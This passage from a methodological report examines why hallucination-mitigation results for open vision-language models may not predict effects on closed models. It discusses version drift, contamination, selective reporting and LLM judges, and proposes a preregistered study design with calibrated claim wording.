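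Redactions might do less harm for a mitigation method than for a safety investigation. A company might reasonably keep secret which layers it steered, but readers could still check a forecast against the error rates with and without the method. If the company withheld those rates too, outsiders would have only its statement that the method worked, and could not tell whether the method had removed a third of the errors or only a handful.

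## How can the inference from open to closed models go wrong?

A forecast for a closed model can fail because the method never reduced hallucination in the open models, as the audits of contrastive decoding showed. Even if the gains on open models are real, the forecast can fail because the closed model has changed or already contains a similar remedy. The way researchers choose, grade and publish their tests can also make an effect look larger or more general than it is.

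### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examine what a study can show when its subject is a closed model. By this they mean everything behind a chat window or hosted service, including hidden steps before and after the language model. They discuss text models, but their three problems apply equally to VLMs:

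- The versioning problem is that a provider can change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. A result is reliable only for the version that researchers tested.
- The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't separate the language model from the hidden prompts, filters and tools around it.
- The information restriction problem is that users get finished text, while many measurements need probabilities or internal states.

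Their main conclusions depend on what a researcher wants to infer:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, after mitigating the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, after also mitigating credit assignment | Yes |
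| Explain a model from its behavior | Only in principle, after mitigating all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, though it may take training data or code |

Evaluating a mitigation method means evaluating a model, which requires a version that doesn't change during the study. Using open models to predict the effect on a closed one also involves comparing models, and arguing that the effect should carry over involves explaining them. Most claims about closed models therefore fall in the rows marked "only in principle".

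### The same name, a different model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) give the best-known example of the versioning problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

The effect of one method, an instruction to reason step by step, also changed. The researchers compared results with and without it on the prime numbers and on a second task that involved counting "happy" numbers (a class of integers defined by the squares of their digits).

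| Gain from step-by-step prompting (points) | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prime numbers | +24.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | +56.6 | +3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prime numbers | −0.9 | +15.8 |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | −1.6 | +20.6 |

By June, GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction, and the average length of its answers about prime numbers had fallen from 638 characters to 4. A prediction, based on open models, that the prompt would help GPT-4 would have been correct in March but not in June.

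Part of the drop in accuracy came from a change in bias. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They added 500 composite numbers with no small factors and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so neither version showed much ability to tell these composites from primes. Similarly, a change in yes-bias can change a model's POPE score a great deal without any change in what the model can recognize. The March version's 84.0 percent comes from a revised test that included easy composite numbers, such as even numbers, which probably explains the high score.

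Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's capabilities come mostly from expensive initial training, which developers rarely repeat, and that developers regularly adjust its behavior through cheaper fine-tuning. If they're right, updates are more likely to disrupt a method that relies on behavior, such as following an instruction, than one that relies on what the vision encoder can detect. OpenAI acknowledged that some tasks might get worse even as most measures improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

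A claim that a method "would help GPT-4" therefore doesn't refer to one fixed model. Naming a dated version solves this only while the provider keeps that version available. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could make their comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available. Michaelov and colleagues say providers could solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and guaranteeing both. They know of no provider that does all three.

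### Why a direct test is weaker than it looks

Running the method on the closed model avoids the need for proxies, but the result reflects the whole product on a particular date. Even a developer's own scores can depend on parts that users don't see. After publishing *Thinking with images* (2025), OpenAI revised three of its image scores for o3 because the original evaluation left out a change to the system prompt, the instructions a provider adds before the user's message.

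Suppose an outsider adds "Mention only objects you can see" to every request, and the closed model hallucinates as often as before. The model may ignore such instructions, or the provider's hidden prompt may already contain one. In the second case, the instruction works, but the test shows no effect because repeating it changes nothing. A drop in hallucinations would be ambiguous too, because the instruction may have changed how a filter treats the answer. Without knowing which part of the product produced the result, the outsider has little basis for predicting whether it will hold after an update.

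There are still good reasons to test products as companies sell them. A hospital doesn't use a language model in isolation, so it needs to know how often the complete product invents a finding. Michaelov and colleagues accept using closed models to study how AI affects people and to show that a harmful behavior can occur. They also say that if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate whole products even if they couldn't explain the results.

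Their general advice is to use an open-weight model whenever possible. That makes sense for finding out how a mitigation method works, but a hospital can't learn from an open model whether the method helps with the product it has bought. A dated test on that product is better evidence than any forecast from open models, even though the result may not hold for the next version.

### Remedies that the product already contains

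A closed model's developer may have built in a remedy similar to the one a researcher proposes. Woo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's hallucinations by choosing a way to mark, crop or partly blur each picture. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, crop, zoom into and rotate pictures by themselves as they reason. According to OpenAI, o3 scored 95.7 percent on V*, a test of visual search, so an external cropping tool could add at most 4.3 points there. (The company has since removed both models from ChatGPT.)

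*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a similar feature at Google. When someone asks the model to count the fingers on a hand, it can write code that draws a numbered box around each finger, then count from the marked picture. Letting the model run code improved results by 5 to 10 percent on most image benchmarks. A researcher who tested numbered boxes on open models without this feature would probably overestimate how much the boxes would help Gemini.

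How much a second remedy adds depends on whether it corrects the same errors as the first. Suppose a model makes 20 errors per 100 answers, and each of two remedies removes 40 percent of the errors when used alone. If they act independently, the first leaves 12 errors and the second reduces that to 7.2. If both correct the same 8 errors, the second adds nothing. Outsiders can check this for Gemini 3 Flash's code execution, which developers who use the model can turn on or off. They can't check it for a remedy that is part of the model's training.

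Adding a remedy that a closed model already has can also do harm. GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the objects in Woo and colleagues' POPE test, so a method that made it more cautious could make it miss even more.

Step-by-step prompting may have a similar problem in models that already reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a fall in accuracy of up to 36.3 percent when researchers used it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. But the fall was measured against a different model, GPT-4o, so the prompting may not have caused it.

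### Choosing proxies on which the method works

Researchers can make a method look more reliable by reporting only the open models it helps most. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) shows how much the choice could matter. Its training method reduced average hallucination scores by these amounts:

| Open model | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.5 |
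| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 12.3 |

The average across all four models is 18.1 percent. If the researchers had reported only the top two, it would have been 23.1 percent and the method would have seemed much more consistent. Because they reported all four, readers can see the variation.

A team can select models this way without being dishonest. It may develop a method on one model, adjust it until it works there, and then add other models that suit it. Fu and colleagues, for example, chose most of the models for their prompt because those models follow instructions relatively well. That choice is reasonable if the claim covers only such models, but it can't support a claim about VLMs in general.

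Reporting only the best results can even make a method that has no effect on average look beneficial. Suppose its true effect varies between model families with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.7 points. A team that tests eight families and reports the best three will, on average, report a reduction of 3.2 points. The method may really have helped those three families, but their results are weak evidence of how it would affect a ninth.

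### Failures that nobody publishes

A team that reports all its results can still contribute to a misleading literature if teams with poor results publish nothing. Unpublished tests are hard to count, but an invented example shows how they could affect a forecast.

Suppose a method reduces hallucination by 2 points in every open model, many teams test it with a standard error of 2 points, and only those that find a statistically significant reduction publish. To be significant, a measured reduction has to exceed 3.9 points. About 17 percent of teams will find one that large, and their results will average 5 points, two and a half times the true effect.

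The published results will also look too consistent. Their standard deviation will be about 0.9 points, less than half what measurement error alone should produce. A meta-analysis of these papers would therefore find no variation between models and give a narrow prediction interval around the wrong number. Adding more published papers wouldn't help if the same filter had selected them.

### Test images in the training data

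Many CHAIR and POPE results come from MSCOCO photographs, which developers have used both to train and to test models, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). If test images are in a model's training data (known as contamination), the test may not show how the model handles new pictures.

If a closed model was trained on some of a benchmark's photographs, this contamination can make a mitigation method look less useful than it is. Suppose the model makes 10 errors per 100 questions about new photographs but only 2 per 100 about photographs it was trained on. If it was trained on 60 percent of the benchmark's photographs, its measured error rate would be 5.2 percent. A method that removes 30 percent of errors would appear to prevent about 1.6 errors per 100 questions, but it would prevent 3 per 100 on new photographs.

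A method tested on an open model can gain an unfair advantage if it was fitted on data similar to the test data. AFTER could have gained one in Fazli and colleagues' comparison, because they had fitted part of it on AMBER data. Some of that gain might not carry over to new images, even on the same model.

Outsiders can look for signs of contamination in a closed model. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked models to fill in a missing word in an image's caption. They then repeated the test with the caption translated into Chinese and back into English, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. A model that has memorized the original should do worse on the new wording. After rewording, accuracy fell by 3.2 points for a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with MSCOCO captions and by 0.6 points for one they trained without those captions.

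On 1,000 MSCOCO captions, accuracy fell by 3.7 points for GPT-4o, 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Song and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally more contaminated than open ones, but the evidence for any single closed model is weak. Their figures imply that GPT-4o got 231 previously correct answers wrong and 194 previously wrong answers right. McNemar's test gives $p$ of about 0.08 for that split, and higher values for the other two models.

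A clean result from such tests is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open models on popular benchmarks and found that existing detection methods either missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. Their own method, which changes the meaning of the test material and checks whether the model can still answer, worked on the contaminated models they built.

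Developers can search their own training data for overlap with tests. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), such a search flagged and removed 0.19 percent of a training corpus for overlap with 62 tests. The largest share, 0.071 percent of the corpus, matched VQAv2, which uses MSCOCO photographs. Even a share that small can matter, because it would be 71,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million. A closed model's developer may have done the same cleaning, but outsiders usually can't check.

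### Judges that share the errors they grade

Programs can't easily score free-form answers, so researchers often use a strong closed model as the judge. In *HALP* (2026), for example, GPT-4 compared answers from eight VLMs with reference answers to label hallucinations.

Current judges miss many errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) took good answers to questions about images and made about 1,250 flawed versions, for instance by adding a statue to the description of a park that has only trees. People checked that each change deserved a lower score. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5.

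| How the judge graded | Flawed answers not penalized (%, range across the four judges) |
|---|---|
| One answer, overall score | 32–44 |
| One answer, separate scores for criteria such as accuracy | 25–33 |
| One answer, with a correct answer for reference | 15–22 |
| Choice between the good and flawed answers | 13–23 |

Asking judges to choose between two answers looks much better, but they rated an answer and a harmless rewording of it as equally good in at most 23 percent of cases. A judge that compares answers with and without a mitigation method could therefore prefer one set because of its wording. For the same reason, the last row may overstate how many errors the judges noticed.

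Undetected errors can distort a method's measured effect in either direction. Suppose an open model makes 20 errors per 100 answers, and the judge misses 8 of them because it makes the same mistakes. If a method removes 6 of the 12 errors the judge detects, the measured error count falls by 50 percent, when the true reduction is 30 percent. If the method instead removes 6 of the 8 errors the judge misses, it appears to have no effect.

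The inference from open to closed models is especially misleading when the model grading the answers is also the model the claim is about. A study might use GPT-4o to grade LLaVA's answers and then argue that the method would help GPT-4o. GPT-4o is most likely to miss the errors it shares with LLaVA, so the measured improvement would come mainly from errors that GPT-4o doesn't make.

The same judge can also overrate one model and underrate another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated that of stronger ones. They recommend comparing the judge's grades with known answers for every pair of judge and model. Without this check, a difference between a weak proxy and a strong target could come partly from the grading.

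A judge model that can interpret an image correctly may still accept a wrong answer about it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports error rates of 30.5 and 23.5 percent for two judges. Often a judge answered correctly when asked directly about the image, but then accepted a plausible answer that contradicted the image. These errors were at least about as common as those caused by misreading the image.

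Using several judges helps only if they miss different errors. If three judges each miss 30 percent of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 22 percent, but if all three miss the same errors, it still misses 30 percent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a shared bias in work on text models, where judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match how the model described itself, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. Judges can therefore agree closely and still be a poor substitute for checking a sample by hand.

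### Claims that nobody can refute

A developer's trial can fail for several reasons even if the researchers' claim is true, as the earlier example of a steering vector for GPT-6 Astra showed. But if the researchers would use those reasons to dismiss every bad result, their claim doesn't predict how any trial will turn out.

A claim about a closed model can be falsifiable even if outsiders can't test it. For example, the developer could disprove the prediction "This method will lower the AMBER hallucination rate of a named version by 2 to 4 points." But if the developer never runs the test, researchers can gain attention from a bold claim with little risk of being proved wrong. Readers should judge such a claim by the evidence from open models and not count the lack of a refutation in its favor.

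### What each mistake costs

Results on open models can lead people to trust a method that does nothing for the closed model, or to dismiss one that would have helped. Which mistake is worse depends on how they use the prediction.

Take a hospital where a closed VLM drafts reports on 10,000 medical images and invents a finding in 300 of them. Doctors who check a draft catch 90 percent of the invented findings. A mitigation method that worked on open models might halve the number of invented findings, or it might do nothing. These numbers are made up, but they show how the costs compare:

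| Invented findings left in the final reports | Method works | Method does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the method, check every draft | 30 | 30 |
| Use the method, check every draft | 15 | 30 |
| Use the method, check half the drafts | about 83 | 165 |

If the hospital keeps all its checks, dismissing a good method leads to 15 extra errors, and trusting a useless one wastes only the money and time spent on it. The serious harm comes from false reassurance, when the hospital cuts back on checking because it believes the method works. In this example, even a method that works as promised wouldn't make up for checking only half the drafts. If nobody checks the drafts, dismissing a good method does more harm, because it leaves 300 invented findings instead of 150. The method could also make the model leave out real findings, which this table doesn't include.

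The hospital could reduce the harm by checking the drafts most likely to be wrong, but this may be difficult with a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a task that needs confidence estimates, most of which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. With text-only access, the hospital can prompt the model for a confidence score, but the score isn't guaranteed to match those probabilities.

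Medical benchmarks can also overstate how accurate a model will be on a hospital's new patients. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. The two highest published accuracies on one benchmark, 82.5 and 89.6 percent, came from models whose training data covered 92.3 percent of the patient cases in the test. One of these models, WSI-LLaVA, scored higher on questions about patients from its training data than on questions about other patients.

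Removing shared patients may not be enough, because slides from the same hospital can share features unrelated to disease. In that study, a simple classifier could identify where a slide came from with a score of at least 0.955, where 1 is perfect. A mitigation method tested only on slides from familiar hospitals might therefore do worse on slides from others.

Contamination isn't equally severe in every medical benchmark, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every good result as contamination. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and benchmark and flagged two, but one of those flags turned out to reflect how the benchmark grouped its questions. In another check, 19.8 percent of one benchmark's images closely resembled figures in a collection of medical publications, but on inspection the matches showed different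 patients.

The two decisions therefore need different amounts of evidence. Good results on varied open models may be enough to justify a trial in which doctors still check every draft. If the method needs access to the model's weights, those results may be enough to justify a test by the developer. Reducing the doctors' checks would require results from the product itself, on images like the hospital's own, and another test after each update.

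## How should such a study be designed and its claim worded?

Researchers can avoid many of these mistakes by making the important decisions before they have results. In an invented example, researchers study a method that adds a second picture to each question. When someone asks whether a photograph contains a bench, an object detector finds the region that looks most like one, and the VLM receives an enlarged crop of that region alongside the original photograph. The researchers can run the method on eight families of open models, but they want to make a claim about Model T, which is closed. They can't query Model T because its developer has released it only to selected partners, as Google first did with Gemini 4 Carbon.

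### Name the version, the task and the score

The claim should concern one version of Model T, identified by its release date if it has no version number. The task is yes/no questions about objects in ordinary photographs. The main score is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes". The team also reports this share for present objects, because the method might only make the model answer "no" more often.

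If nobody on the team can query the target, the study needs an established test for the forecast and a new set of questions to check that the gains on open models don't depend on the familiar ones. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and recommend new questions over reused ones. They warn that researchers who keep working to improve scores on one benchmark end up selecting techniques that suit it, which could easily have happened with POPE. The forecast still needs an established test because Model T's error rate has to come from someone with access, who will probably have used one. Suppose an evaluator with access reports that Model T says "yes" to 4 percent of absent objects on that test.

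Kearns describes two older criteria from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. By these criteria, a method's gain on the established questions should also appear on the new ones. If accuracy on text-only arithmetic rose just as much, the team would have little reason to describe the gain as reduced hallucination.

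### State the mechanism and what would show it absent

The team's explanation is that a small region gives the vision encoder little detail, so the model falls back on what such scenes usually contain. The enlarged crop provides the missing detail. If that's right, the open models should show a particular pattern:

- The crop helps more when the detector picks a small region than when it picks a large one.
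- A crop of the same size from a random part of the photograph helps much less. This is the sham control.
- Models that already enlarge parts of a picture gain less. Zhao and colleagues describe LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL as working this way.

If random crops work as well as the chosen ones, the explanation is wrong. The method might still improve scores, but the team would need another reason to expect the same improvement on Model T. At this stage, the team should also check Model T's documentation to see whether the model already crops and enlarges pictures itself, as OpenAI's o3 did.

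The method also requires a model to handle two pictures at once, and open models may be worse at this. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about several images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 63.1, while the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 49.1. Newer models have since replaced all three. If a similar gap remains, the second picture might cause errors in some of the open models and make the forecast for Model T too low.

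### Choose the open models before running them

The open models in that benchmark come from seven families: LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL, Phi, MiniCPM-V, Ovis and Mantis. Adding Gemma makes eight. The team would use the strongest recent version of each that it can run and that accepts two pictures. It should also list the language model each version is built on, since some families share one. MiniCPM-V 2.6, for example, uses a Qwen language model.

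ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers to check that authors explain their choice of models and connect it to the scope of the claim. Availability alone would be a poor explanation for the choice if the claim is about Model T. The plan should also say when the team may drop a model, for instance if more than 5 percent of its ordinary answers are neither "yes" nor "no". The team should not drop a model because the method makes it worse.

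### Fix the settings without the target's answers

The team must choose how much to enlarge the crop, and a bad choice could reverse the effect. When Zhang and colleagues added their optimized noise to pictures, faint noise improved InternVL2's accuracy, but noise at eight or more times the usual strength made the model less accurate than it was on the original pictures. They also gave each model its own settings, whereas Fazli and colleagues kept each method's published settings, which they describe as closer to how people would use the methods in practice.

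The team can't tune settings on Model T, so the rule for choosing a setting has to work without Model T's answers. For example, the team could try enlarging the crop by factors of two, three and four on practice questions, pick the setting with the best average across seven families, and test it on the eighth, repeating this until each family has been left out once.

The team can also tune the method for each model, but should report those results separately. Suppose the method reduces hallucinations by an average of 38 percent with this tuning and 30 percent without it. The forecast for someone who uses the method without tuning it should start from 30 percent. The 38 percent figure is relevant to what Model T's developer might achieve by tuning the method.

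### Register the plan, then the forecast

The team needs to register its plan before running any model, and its forecast after it has the open-model results but before anyone tests Model T. Registering means putting a dated copy in a public archive where the team can't alter it.

Suppose the 95 percent prediction interval for one further model is a reduction of 7 to 48 percent. For Model T, whose rate is 4 percent without the method, the forecast with the method is 2.8 percent, with a range of 2.1 to 3.7 percent.

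The team then states what would count against the forecast. One reasonable rule is that the forecast fails if the 95 percent confidence interval from a test on Model T lies entirely outside 7 to 48 percent, or if the model's recognition of objects that are present drops by at least 2 points. The team should also list the only excuses it will accept for a failure, such as a test on a different version. Even a well-made interval will miss about one model in twenty, so one failure wouldn't show that the method is useless elsewhere.

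Whether a test can contradict the forecast depends on its size. Let $b$ be the share of answers about absent objects that the method corrects and $c$ the share it spoils. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the number of absent objects needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

If the method corrects 1.6 percent of the answers and makes another 0.4 percent wrong, the error rate falls from 4.0 to 2.8 percent and the test needs about 1,100 absent objects. If it corrects only 0.7 percent and still makes 0.4 percent wrong, the error rate falls to 3.7 percent and the test needs about 9,600.

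A test with 9,600 absent objects is also more likely than one with 1,100 to show that a forecast is wrong. Suppose the method spoiled as many answers as it corrected, 0.4 percent each, and so had no net effect. With 1,100 absent objects, the confidence interval would usually still overlap the forecast range. With 9,600, it would usually fall below that range. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors justify their sample size in this way. They found that only 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

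### Publish a test that others can run

The team publishes a program that makes the crops, sends the questions to any service that accepts pictures, and calculates the scores with and without the method. Someone with access to Model T could then run the test without the team's help. For the open models, Michaelov and colleagues advise recording where and when the team downloaded each one, along with the hardware and software.

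If the team also published the new questions, a developer might train on them before anyone runs the test. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some questions back. The team can still commit to those questions by publishing a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits it. When someone is ready to test Model T, the team sends the file, and the tester checks it against the hash. The test passes the questions through the provider's service, so they may no longer be fresh afterward.

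### What the existing guidance covers

Michaelov and colleagues offer a three-question checklist. Does a main claim depend on a model's behavior generalizing? Is the system clearly identified, stable and available for others to check? Is there enough information about it to support the claim? The team can answer yes to the second question for the open models by giving links and download dates. The answer for Model T is no, which the checklist allows only with a strong justification.

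The third question comes with advice for seven research goals, from calculating a benchmark score to explaining why a model behaves as it does. The list doesn't include forecasting a method's effect on an untested model. The closest goal is probably testing whether a design feature changes a model's behavior, but that requires enough information about the design to rule out other causes, which Model T's developer hasn't published.

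ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to request a comparison with a closed model only if it "directly bears on the claim". Michaelov and colleagues summarize this as advice not to ask for closed models as baselines, but the exception applies if the team claims that its method helps Model T. Reviewers could then ask for a test on Model T, which the team can't run, so it has to make a weaker claim.

ACL Rolling Review accepts that such a test can be reasonable despite problems such as contamination, but Michaelov and colleagues consider comparisons with closed models unreliable until someone solves the versioning and credit assignment problems. A team that gets access could satisfy both by limiting its claim to the results for one product on one date.

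Bean and colleagues address a different problem, whether a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure. A benchmark could follow all eight of their recommendations and still poorly predict how a method would affect another model. None of the three sources explains how to register a forecast for a model that the team cannot test.

### Wording for four levels of support

Because the guidance sets no thresholds for such claims, the minimum evidence in this table is a proposal.

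| Wording | Model sentence | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Can be applied" | "Anyone with access to Model T can apply the method, which needs only picture input and text output." | Current documentation showing that the target allows every step, including any tuning |
| "May help" | "The method may help Model T. It reduced hallucination in six of eight open families and increased it in one." | Reductions in at least two unrelated families that survive a sham control and a check on informativeness; nothing known about the target that rules out the mechanism; all failures reported |
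| "Is expected to help by this range" | "On these questions, the method is expected to lower this version's hallucination rate by 7 to 48 percent (95 percent prediction interval)." | A registered forecast whose range excludes zero, from a procedure that also worked on left-out families, including the strongest |
| "Has been shown to help" | "In a test on this date, the method lowered this version's rate from 4.0 to 2.9 percent." | A large enough test on the target itself, with and without the method, including the same controls |

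Not every study has to follow these steps in order. A developer could show that a method helps its own model without testing any open models. For a steering vector, the first sentence would have to say that only the developer can apply it. If the invented study's interval had run from a 53 percent reduction to a 5 percent increase, the team would have to write "may help".

"May help" is a conjecture, and ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to check that authors mark conjectures clearly. It also lets authors mention a larger ambition as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve it. An introduction could therefore say that the team hopes to make closed models more reliable, as long as the abstract and conclusion don't present this as a result.

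### Three sentences, corrected

Woo and colleagues describe their method of choosing a mark for each picture as "applicable to both open-source and proprietary LVLMs" (large VLMs). They tested it on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so they could have made a stronger claim about those two. For other closed models, the description leaves out a condition, because the router that chooses the mark learns from the target model's own answers. They did show that a router can work on a new collection of photographs, since one trained on MSCOCO raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random GQA questions from 81.2 to 82.7 percent, compared with 83.5 for one trained on GQA. But they still used that router with the model it had learned from. A more exact claim would be: "The method reduced hallucination in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Using it on another model requires training a new router on that model's answers."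 The team couldn't train such a router for Model T.

Zhang and colleagues write that their image noise works in a "fully black-box manner requiring no access or modification to the LVM". But the method has to query the model, and by their formula and settings, one round of optimization uses about 23 answers for each question about a picture. They tested it on eight open models, so the claim should read: "The method needs repeated answers from the model and settings chosen for that model. It raised POPE accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points on eight open models, and we have not tested it on closed ones."

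Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters, but their conclusion reports improvements "across multiple metrics on SOTA VLMs" (state-of-the-art VLMs). Earlier in the paper, they use the same term for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so a reader could easily think that the result covers those closed models too, although the paper makes no explicit claim about them. Replacing "SOTA VLMs" with the names of the two tested models would prevent this misreading.

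Other papers show that a careful claim can be short. The conclusion of *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced LURE, limits its result to "six open-source LVLMs". *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) describes its method as transferable only across open-source models, because it needs internal activations. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) acknowledges that CEI's need for internal states limits its use on closed models.

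The most useful statements of limitations also include what remains to be tested. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations in text models, outlines a version of its method that would need only a model's answers. This version would delete or replace keywords in a question and check whether the answer changes. The researchers leave testing it on closed frontier models to future work.

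Fazli and colleagues write that larger or newer models "may respond differently" to the methods they tested. This wording suits a mitigation study better than that of Chen and colleagues, who caution that the small open models in their detection study may hallucinate at different rates from frontier models. A warning about rates isn't enough for a mitigation method, because two models with different rates could still benefit equally from it.
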